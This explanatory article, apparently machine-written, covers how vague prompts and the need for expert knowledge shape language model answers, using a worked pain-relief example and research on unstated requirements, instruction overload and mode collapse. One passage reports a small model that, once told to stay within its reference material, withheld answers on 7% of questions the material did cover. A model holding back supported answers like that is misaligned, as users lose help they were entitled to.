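# How vague prompts and the need for expert knowledge affect language model answers

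## What counts as a vague prompt, specialist knowledge and expert judgement

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People use these models to look up facts, draft documents and get advice on health, money or law, and the quality of the answers varies with how they ask and what they ask about. An answer may be poor because the prompt leaves out something the right answer depends on, or because the right answer takes training that few people have, even when the prompt says everything necessary. These two causes are easy to confuse because both can produce several sensible, familiar points where a specialist who knew the case would have chosen one and rejected another.

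### One request in four versions

Suppose two people want to know what to take for pain. One has a sprained ankle and the other has an arthritic knee. Each could ask a vague question or a detailed one.

| | Vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | "What can I take for the pain?" | "I'm 30 and healthy, take no medicines, am not pregnant, and have no allergies or past ulcers. I sprained my ankle yesterday. What can I take for the pain?" |
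| **Specialist** | "What can I take for my bad knee? I'm on a blood pressure tablet." | "I'm 72, with osteoarthritis of the knee. I take one tablet a day of losartan with hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. My last kidney test was normal, and I have no other illness, allergy or past ulcer. I've tried nothing for the knee yet. What should I take?" |

The complete ankle question is easy to answer. *NSAIDs*, a page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists sprains among the common uses of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which include ibuprofen, and advises that most adults can take them. The vague ankle question has no such simple answer because anyone might be asking. The NHS page *Who can and cannot take ibuprofen* advises that the drug may not suit someone who is pregnant or has a stomach ulcer, asthma, or a heart, liver or kidney condition. A good reply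 would ask about these factors or make its advice depend on them.

The complete knee question includes every important detail, but it is still hard to answer because it requires knowledge of drug interactions. Losartan belongs to a class of blood pressure drugs called RAS inhibitors, and hydrochlorothiazide is a diuretic, which makes the body shed water. Pharmacists call the combination of these two kinds of drug with an oral NSAID the "triple whammy". In *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan*, Maese, Ito and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of over two million people in which the combination roughly doubled the risk of acute kidney injury. They also point out that some tablets already contain two of the three drugs, so adding an NSAID to one of these tablets produces the full combination. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, so the tablets that were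 fine for the ankle are a poor choice for this patient.

The obvious alternative is paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America). In a leaflet, Choosing Wisely Canada, a campaign against unnecessary treatment, says it is often the best choice for people with high blood pressure and warns them to avoid all NSAIDs, with no exception for gels. But England's guideline body NICE, in its *Visual summary on the management of osteoarthritis*, tells clinicians not to offer paracetamol routinely for osteoarthritis, and to offer an NSAID gel for the knee instead. A good answer therefore has to choose between conflicting advice from two reputable sources. A defensible answer would be to try the gel first, avoid ibuprofen tablets unless a doctor agrees, use paracetamol only occasionally, and check the plan with a pharmacist.

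The vague knee question needs all of that, and before it the name of the tablet and the cause of the pain.

### What makes a prompt vague

A vague prompt omits, blurs or leaves ambiguous something the right answer depends on. A complete prompt makes the same request but states everything a grader will look for. Researchers mostly use the term "underspecified", which *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

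*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It treats a problem $P$ as a set of variables with possible values, constraints linking them, some values already known, and a target $Y$ to be found. $\Omega(P)$ is the set of all full assignments of values that fit what is known. If every assignment in $\Omega(P)$ gives $Y$ the same value, the question has an answer. If $Y$ can still take two or more values, the question is underspecified, and the size $k$ of the smallest set of further facts guaranteed to settle it measures how underspecified it is. In the paper's example, a guessing game, an animal that can swim may be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers), so $k=3$, although the first fact is enough if the animal is a shark.

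The ankle question is lopsided in the same way. A single "yes", such as to a past ulcer, is enough to put ibuprofen in doubt, but clearing it takes a "no" to every item on the list. The formal definition still fits advice imperfectly, because it assumes a single right value of $Y$ and most advice has a range of acceptable ones.

Vagueness takes three forms. In the first, something is simply missing, such as the ankle patient's medical history. In the second, a word has several meanings: "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could concern a football team or a baseball team. That example appears in Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, who sort such questions more finely and give unstated standards a class of their own (the "best" smartwatch, by what measure?). The third form is a loose word in place of a technical one.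 Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, produced it deliberately when testing deep research agents, models that search, read and write a long cited report in answer to one request. In a question about NSAIDs and a type of brain haemorrhage they changed "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". The new phrase has only one meaning, but it covers too much, since paracetamol relieves pain and is not an NSAID. "Blood pressure tablet" in the knee question does the same damage, hiding two drugs behind one everyday name. (Loose terminology was one of three kinds of gap Wen and colleagues found in researchers' own queries.)

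Researchers use "underspecification" in different ways. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) explains that, for linguists, every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, but an underspecified sentence need not be ambiguous. For example, "Don't spend too much" has one reading but leaves out what not to spend. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks in a controlled way, uses "underspecification" only for missing information and treats ambiguity separately. The term "vague prompt" covers both missing information and ambiguity.

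Different forms of vague prompt can do different harm. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, on instructions with either missing or ambiguous information. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information did. When the missing item was a constraint, though, nothing in the instructions gave agents a reason to stop. They finished slightly more often than with full instructions (by 0.5 percentage points), but every finished run broke the constraint.

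### What does not make a prompt vague

A prompt's length is a bad guide to whether it is vague. "What is the capital of France?" is six words long and complete. Yang and colleagues describe a detailed but incomplete prompt for a travel assistant, which sets out the task, the tone and a ban on handling bookings, but not whether to mention visas or warn about the weather. Some omissions do not matter, such as the knee patient's eye colour, which would not affect the answer. *LHAW* tests which omissions matter by running agents on the shortened task and sorting the gaps into those that make agents fail consistently, those that make results diverge, and those that are benign.

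An open question is harder to separate from a vague one. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) places both on one scale of underspecification, from "What is the best team in the league?" through "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" to closed questions of fact. Here, a question counts as vague if learning one more fact about the asker would turn a good answer into a bad one. The mRNA request is open, because many different summaries would serve the same reader well. "Is coffee good for you?", another of the paper's examples, looks just as open but is vague, because a reply praising coffee's antioxidants could mislead someone with high blood pressure. The distinction is one of degree, since even the mRNA summary has to suit the reader's level.

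Vagueness is different from prompt sensitivity, a term that *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reserves for changes in a model's behaviour when only the wording, order or format of an equivalent request changes. "Ibuprofen or paracetamol?" and "Paracetamol or ibuprofen?" ask for the same thing, so a different recommendation would be a fault in the model. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that much of the apparent instability came from minimal prompts that didn't properly state the task or the permitted labels, and that clear instructions reduced it. An experiment that rewords a vague prompt therefore measures the effects of both vagueness and prompt sensitivity.

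### Specialist knowledge and expert judgement

Specialist knowledge means the facts, terms and methods that trained people in a field have and most others lack. In the knee case, it includes the classes of the two blood pressure drugs and how the third drug interacts with them. NSAIDs narrow the blood vessels that supply the kidney, RAS inhibitors lower the pressure at which it filters, and diuretics further reduce its blood flow. Training doesn't guarantee such knowledge, as Maese and colleagues report that awareness of this combination, known as the triple whammy, is as low as about 30% among pharmacists.

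Expert judgement is the further step of deciding which considerations matter in this case, how to weigh them, and which common advice to reject. An answer to the complete knee question could explain the triple whammy correctly, describe gels, tablets and paracetamol with the drawbacks of each, recommend exercise, and suggest talking to a doctor. Every sentence would be true, and some would require specialist knowledge, but the patient still wouldn't know what to buy. The answer could also fail by recommending regular paracetamol because that is the usual safe advice. MIMS's *Topical first, opioids never*, an article in the medical trade press, describes this habit among family doctors and the guideline's challenge to it.

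Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, trace the distinction to Aristotle's phronesis, or practical wisdom, and to later studies of how professionals think. In their account, the same rule means different things in different places, and no formula settles conflicts between legitimate aims. They also argue that parts of this judgement are irreducibly human. Their test of 25 existing models cannot establish that claim, but the definition does not depend on it.

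Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, likewise call domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient" when they choose experts to set grading standards. (Their company, Forum AI, builds evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the claim.) They also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that expert intuition deserves trust only where the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. The knee case meets that condition only in part. A doctor soon hears whether the pain went away. But kidney injury is rare enough (about 9 cases per 1,000 users of the triple combination a year, in one study that Maese and colleagues cite) that a doctor could prescribe badly for years and never see the harm. Good judgement about that risk therefore depends more on published evidence than on experience.

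*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes the script concordance test, which medical schools use to test judgement separately from recall. The student reads a case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then learns one new fact and marks on a scale how strongly that fact counts for or against the proposal. The score depends on how closely the student's mark matches those of an expert panel. In the knee example, the proposal might be ibuprofen tablets, and the new fact might be that the patient's blood pressure tablet contains a diuretic.

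Language models can fail to use knowledge they have. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, put 81 breast cancer questions to four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared the answers with the votes of a specialist panel. In seven scenarios no model mentioned a pivotal drug trial that bore on the choice, although at least one of them knew of the trial, having applied it correctly elsewhere. The evidence is modest, since each model answered each question once and one oncologist judged the disagreements. The panel's votes were also an imperfect standard, because in eight of the 81 questions the oncologist credited the models with sound options that the panel had underweighted.

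### How models learn to answer, and how others grade them

A language model writes an answer by computing how likely each possible next fragment of text is, selecting one, adding it, and repeating until the answer is finished. Researchers can read these probabilities directly in openly available models. Wildenburg and colleagues showed models a less specific sentence beside a more specific one, once with the correct labels and once with the labels swapped, and checked which labelling got the higher probability. The best of their models, the small Mistral 7B, favoured the correct labels 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

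The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real text more probable. Later training changes these numbers again. In preference training, people or an automatic scorer compare or rate whole answers, and the procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. Both stages shape the model's default answer, which is what it writes when a prompt leaves the choice open.

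When an answer has no single correct form, graders often use a rubric, a list of specific criteria, preferably written by experts. A rubric for the knee question might award points for putting the gel first, for warning against ibuprofen tablets and explaining why, and for not recommending daily paracetamol. Either people or a second language model, called a judge model, can apply the rubric. Wen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score reports in this way. They graded the answer to a vague query against the needs expressed in the complete query, so a well-written, well-cited report can lose points for addressing the wrong need.

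Judge models can agree with human experts almost as often as the experts agree with one another. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of financial models built by agents, the judge matched the experts' consensus in 86.7% of 460 cases, and the experts matched one another in 89.4%. The judge's agreement fell from 91.2% on the most mechanical criteria to 82.9% on valuation, which depends more on judgement.

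### Two questions to keep apart

A model may give a disappointing answer because it lacked information about the request or because it lacked expertise, and a wrong answer alone does not show which. A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may reach it without enough information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that on one medical test, a mid-sized model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information, before asking any questions. They therefore record separately whether a model obtained enough facts to determine the answer and whether it then answered correctly.

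*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study with 1,298 members of the British public, found both problems. Three models, now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full text of ten medical scenarios. When participants described the same scenarios in their own words, a relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of the conversations. Missing information seems to explain most of that drop, as 16 of a sample of 30 conversations opened with incomplete information. Participants did worse still in their final answers, naming a relevant condition in under 34.5% of them. But even with the full text, the models chose the right course of action, from self-care to an ambulance, only 56.3% of the time, which missing details cannot explain.

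The four versions of the pain question allow the same separation. If a model answers the complete knee question well but the vague one badly, it lacked information. If it answers the complete ankle question well but the complete knee question badly, it lacked knowledge or judgement. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran a version of the first comparison on factual questions. They used a model with access to the correct answers to rewrite vague questions into complete ones. On the HotpotQA question set, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. Because the rewriting model had the correct answers, this gain is an upper bound on the benefit of complete questions, and a good deal of error still remained.

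Vagueness and the need for specialist knowledge are harder to separate in a conversation than in theory, because it can take specialist knowledge to see that a prompt is vague. A layperson may see nothing missing from "I'm on a blood pressure tablet", but a pharmacist would ask which tablet, because the answer could rule out ibuprofen. A model that lacks this knowledge may also fail to detect that information is missing.

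## How models fill in what a prompt leaves out

A model given a vague prompt such as "What can I take for the pain?" has to answer without knowing who is asking. A short formula helps work out how the answer depends on what the asker might have meant.

### A sum over possible intentions

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible interpretations of the prompt:

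$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a possible answer, and $i$ is a possible intention, which includes both what the asker wants and the unstated facts of the case. The vertical bar means "given". The term $p(i \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to an intention based on the prompt alone, and these probabilities add up to 1 across all possible intentions. The second term, $p(y \mid x, i)$, is the probability that the model would write answer $y$ if it were also given the intention.

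Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user being able to take ibuprofen safely and 0.2 to the user not being able to. If the prompt made clear which was true, the model would recommend ibuprofen 95% of the time to users who can take it safely and 5% of the time to those who can't. When the prompt leaves this out, the chance of the model recommending ibuprofen is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A user with a stomach ulcer who types the vague prompt has the same 77% chance of getting that recommendation, because the model can't tell the two kinds of user apart.

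Extra information helps by moving most of the probability onto one intention. An earlier paper, *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2023), quantifies this for prompts that include worked examples. It gives each piece of text an ambiguity score, which is close to 0 when the intention behind the text is clear. The highest score among the prompt and its examples is $\varepsilon_0$. With $m$ examples that share one intention, the model's answer probabilities differ from those for the true intention by at most $\varepsilon_0^{m+2}$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.5, that limit is 1/4 with no examples and 1/64 with four. The theory is idealised, but *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* found that adding examples made models less sensitive to the wording of a minimal prompt.

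The formula is only a way to describe answer probabilities. It fits any set of them, since one can always assume a single intention, so it is not evidence that a model holds a list of intentions and goes through them.

### When a generic answer is the better choice

Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 1. An answer tailored to one intention scores 0.9 if the asker meant that and 0.2 if not. A generic answer scores 0.5 whatever the asker meant.

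Suppose an answer tailored to one intention scores 0.9 if the user has that intention and 0.2 otherwise, while a generic answer scores 0.5 on average. If the most likely intention has probability 0.5, tailoring the answer to it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average, which is better than the generic answer. With four equally likely intentions, tailoring averages 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, which is worse. The two average the same when the most likely intention has probability 3/7, or about 43%.

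So a generic answer can be a sensible reply to a vague prompt and doesn't by itself show that the model lacks expertise, though a generic answer to a complete prompt is much more worrying. A pharmacist answering the ankle question by post, knowing nothing about the senders, might reasonably send them all the same cautious leaflet.

The result depends on how bad a wrong guess is. A badly tailored answer should perhaps score 0 instead of 0.2 when the advice could cause a bleeding ulcer. In that case, tailoring to an intention with probability 0.5 scores only 0.45 and is the worse choice.

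The formula is also closer to describing a model that draws answers in proportion to their probabilities than one that chooses the best answer. Suppose one intention has probability 0.5 and three others share the rest equally. A model that picked an intention at random according to those probabilities and tailored its answer to it would average about 0.43. It would do better by always giving the generic answer or by always tailoring its answer to the most likely intention.

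The model could instead ask a clarifying question, or it could list the possible readings in one reply with an answer for each, as Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to do in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. Listing the readings should work well for a question about the Giants, with two teams to cover, and less well for the ankle question, where the list of relevant conditions is long.

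Hiremath and Hiremath say "ambiguity collapse" occurs when a model's answers hardly vary even though the prompt has many likely interpretations. This definition is a little too broad to base advice on, because it also covers a model that always gives the same careful, generic reply. Advice should depend on whether the repeated answer assumes the user has one particular intention.

### The same guess every time

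Programming tasks make it easy to detect how a model has interpreted a vague prompt, because a program has to do something definite. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark, in versions that were ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory. They sampled ten programs per task from each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) and counted two programs as the same interpretation if they gave the same outputs on all the test inputs.

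In 50% to 73% of the vague tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically. If the models had spread their answers over the possible intentions, ten attempts should usually have produced at least two readings. In 23% to 55% of the vague tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of the original tasks.

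"Wrong" is a bit harsh in some of these cases. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, while the benchmark's tests required the largest integer. Many programmers would have made the same guess. Still, the result matters to anyone who repeats a question to see whether the answer is reliable, because ten matching answers are weak evidence that the prompt was clear. (Vagueness did make the programs disagree more on average, by a factor of about 2.8. The average hides the many tasks with no disagreement at all.)

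Newer models from different companies can default to the same interpretation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on 120 logic problems that didn't specify which formal meaning of negation to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers in every group of problems, while openly available models varied widely.

But a default is often easy to change. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions using reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material lowered the rate to 0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same sentence lowered the rate from 90% to 6%, but the model then withheld answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

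### How often models guess an unstated requirement

People seem to be leaving more for models to fill in. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a 14.9-percentage-point shift from stating the requested action to leaving it implicit.

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out. They assembled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. About a third came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o generated the rest, 42% of the total by analyzing mistakes in the outputs of three smaller models and the others by listing ways the task could go wrong. The researchers removed near-duplicates and overly specific requirements. Three people per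 task then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept any that at least one person had marked.

Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and omitted the other ten, rotating them so that each requirement was stated as often as it was omitted. Either a short program or a judge model checked whether each output met each requirement. Judge models can be far too generous. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge's score was 0.657 and a program's was 0.213. Yang and colleagues therefore had a person review 1,095 of the verdicts, who agreed with 95.6% of them.

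The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, all of which are now old. When a prompt left a requirement out, the rate at which outputs met it fell by an average of 22.6%, and by as much as 93.1% in the worst case. But the models often did the right thing unprompted. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it without being told to, and this happened in 41.1% of cases. The rate varied a great deal with the kind of requirement:

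| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional (applies only in some cases) | 22.9% |
| From developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From analysis of models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The formula helps explain the pattern. Nearly everyone who asks for a code explanation would like a summary at the top, so the model doesn't need information about the user to include one, whereas the need for a visa warning depends on the traveller and the destination. The low figure for conditional requirements is more striking because the checkers automatically passed any output to which the condition didn't apply.

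The differences between the rows deserve more weight than the overall 41.1%, which depends on the mix of requirements. The largest group of requirements came from models' mistakes, so a low score on that group was likely. The 65.2% for developers' own prompts suggests that many of the instructions developers write cover things the model would have done anyway.

Models were also inconsistent in guessing unstated requirements. The rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with one another, the standard deviation fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but stayed above 7% for unstated ones.

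Model updates also made models worse at meeting some unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, and a developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text would have had no warning of the change.

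Such gaps are hard to find by reading a few outputs. If a requirement is relevant to a share $r$ of requests, the model violates it in a share $v$ of those, and the developer notices a share $n$ of the violations, then the number of outputs the developer must read to find the problem with probability $s$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1 - r\,v\,n)}$$

If a requirement is relevant to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation, the developer would need to read about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They would have to repeat that reading after every update.

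Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning. Models met 83.6% of the stated requirements and 59.5% of the unstated ones, and they guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. The researchers report that the results also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No one seems to have repeated the study exactly on 2026 models.

The closest evidence comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each task had requirements that the user didn't mention but the model could discover by checking the phone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. A good assistant would notice that the audio is in stereo and balanced toward the right, and correct both settings. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the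 tasks.

That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also didn't test versions with the requirements stated, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, its successor GPT-5.1 only 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The margins of error are about six or seven points, so the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. Updates could evidently still make a model worse at meeting unstated requirements, although all of these models have since been replaced.

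### Why stating everything is not a simple cure

Writing every requirement into a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

In about 11% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered success on the other by more than 5%. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow conflicted with asking for a description of the error handling. Other losses, such as an 81.3% fall in GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, had no obvious cause. Yang and colleagues attribute these to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. But the list for code explanations also included a 500-word limit, which may have left little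 room for analogies.

Stating a requirement that matters is still better than leaving it out. In the health and lesson tasks, success fell from 95.0% with one stated requirement to 78.5% with 19, but remained far above the 59.5% for unstated requirements.

Newer models can follow longer lists of rules, but they still miss more as the lists grow. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well. These scores fall faster than accuracy on individual rules, because one broken rule fails the whole essay. If Claude broke each rule independently of the others, 75% at 20 rules would mean that it followed each rule 98.6% of the time, and 24% at 40 rules would mean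 96.5%. These rules are also simpler than most of the requirements in a real task. Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 met all the criteria in 77.9% of expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026) found much worse results in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. Given 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. These figures call for caution because the instructions were drawn at random from a pool of 22 that included contradictions, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Almost every prompt with 20 instructions was therefore impossible to follow in full. Real prompts do contain contradictions, but rarely that many.

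Even an instruction that a model would have followed anyway can make it less likely to solve a task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already solved, described five features of its successful answer (such as its length and method), and added these to the task as requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 91.4% of the tasks again, and 85.0% of the questions that required linking several facts. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the requirements, since models don't always repeat a success. In a check on mathematics, six smaller models failed to solve 2% to 7% of the problems again when the problems were merely reworded at greater length. With the added requirements, the failure rate was 3 to 8 percentage points higher.

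Detail can also mislead. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) made programming problems vaguer, either by loosening the wording or by removing details. In a few cases, at least two models that had failed the original problem solved the vaguer version, and no model did worse. Out of 1,054 problems, vaguer wording had this effect on 33 and missing details on 14.

A developer therefore has to decide which requirements are worth stating. Yang and colleagues built two programs to help with this. One searches for better wordings of the whole prompt and scores each attempt against every requirement separately. The other searches for the best subset of requirements to state. They tested both on Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts with 19 requirements. The first raised average success by 5.8%. The second raised it by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Existing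 optimisers, which did not score each requirement separately, gave inconsistent results.

The gain varied widely around the average from task to task. Dropping requirements raised success from 83.5% to 92.2% for product descriptions, but for travel advice neither program raised it by even one point. On the code task, an existing optimiser given the same budget as the researchers' first program came within 0.2 points of it, but took 2.8 times as long.

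Stronger models may gain less from such rewriting. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise long lists of instructions, merge those that overlapped and state which took priority when they conflicted. This raised GPT-5-mini's success by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself.

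## Why the answer a model falls back on is the familiar one

Nobody can state everything in a prompt, so part of every reply comes from the model's defaults. Researchers have mostly studied these defaults with creative requests, which have no single right answer and make repetition easy to count. For example, most models asked for a metaphor about time write that time is a river. Giving medical advice is a very different task, but the same training shapes those answers too.

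### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the repetition on a large scale. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model, with 25 models in the main analysis. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for a match. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

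These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, vocabulary and rough length. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, though less than the raw scores suggest.

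Schaeffer and colleagues counted the comparisons in 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that 80.5% used a river. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several). In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, 90.2% used a river.

The term for this narrowing is mode collapse, the "mode" being the most common answer. It's unclear whether people would do better on the same request, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they did not use the answers because they suspected that most of the "human" ones came from language models.

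### Pretraining makes common ideas probable

In pretraining, a model loses points whenever it gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a share $f$ of the texts that discuss a certain complaint recommend paracetamol, and the model gives that recommendation a probability of $q$. Its average loss is

$$-f \log q - (1-f)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q = f$. If 80% of the texts recommend paracetamol, training pushes the model towards recommending it 80% of the time, whether or not the advice is good.

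Popular commentary probably outnumbers expert writing on most subjects the public discusses. Knee pain, for example, has presumably produced far more web articles and forum posts than clinical guidelines. This is an assumption, though, and the best evidence on pretraining comes from how models behave rather than from counts of popular and expert texts.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested base models, which have been through pretraining only. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening of a sentence introducing a metaphor about time and let it continue. Its metaphors varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same greeting added, two other base models mostly compared time to a thief, OLMo 3 7B in 85% of its metaphors and Qwen3 8B in 76%.

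So a model can have a strong default before anyone trains it to be an assistant, and the tone of an assistant is enough to bring it out. How often an idea appears in the training text only partly explains the default. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone did not predict which ideas the models would converge on.

A model with only pretraining would also sometimes give a minority view. A recommendation found in 20% of the relevant texts should appear in roughly 20% of its answers. Later training can make that recommendation much rarer.

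### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people whose ratings guide preference training have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no more correct. The idea draws on older findings in psychology, including that people come to like things they have seen before and judge easy-to-read statements as truer.

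To test this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and used two base models to calculate each answer's probability. When one answer was more probable than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 or 1.47 times as high, depending on the base model.

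Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of this effect could be a reasonable preference for clarity. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the answers being compared were not necessarily equally correct, and GPT-4 did the rating in one dataset.

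Zhang and colleagues then worked out what preference training does with such a bias. Take a single prompt, and let $P_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model, usually the model before preference training, gives to answer $y$. The reward for an answer is

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log P_0(y) + c$$

Here $u(y)$ is the answer's true quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias, and $c$ is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The logarithm of a probability is negative and falls with the probability, so unfamiliar answers lose more reward.

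Training looks for new probabilities $P(y)$ that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the reference model. It maximises

$$\sum_y P(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The second sum measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This gives

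$$\log \frac{P^*(y)}{P_0(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

where $P^*$ stands for the best probabilities, and therefore $P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to".

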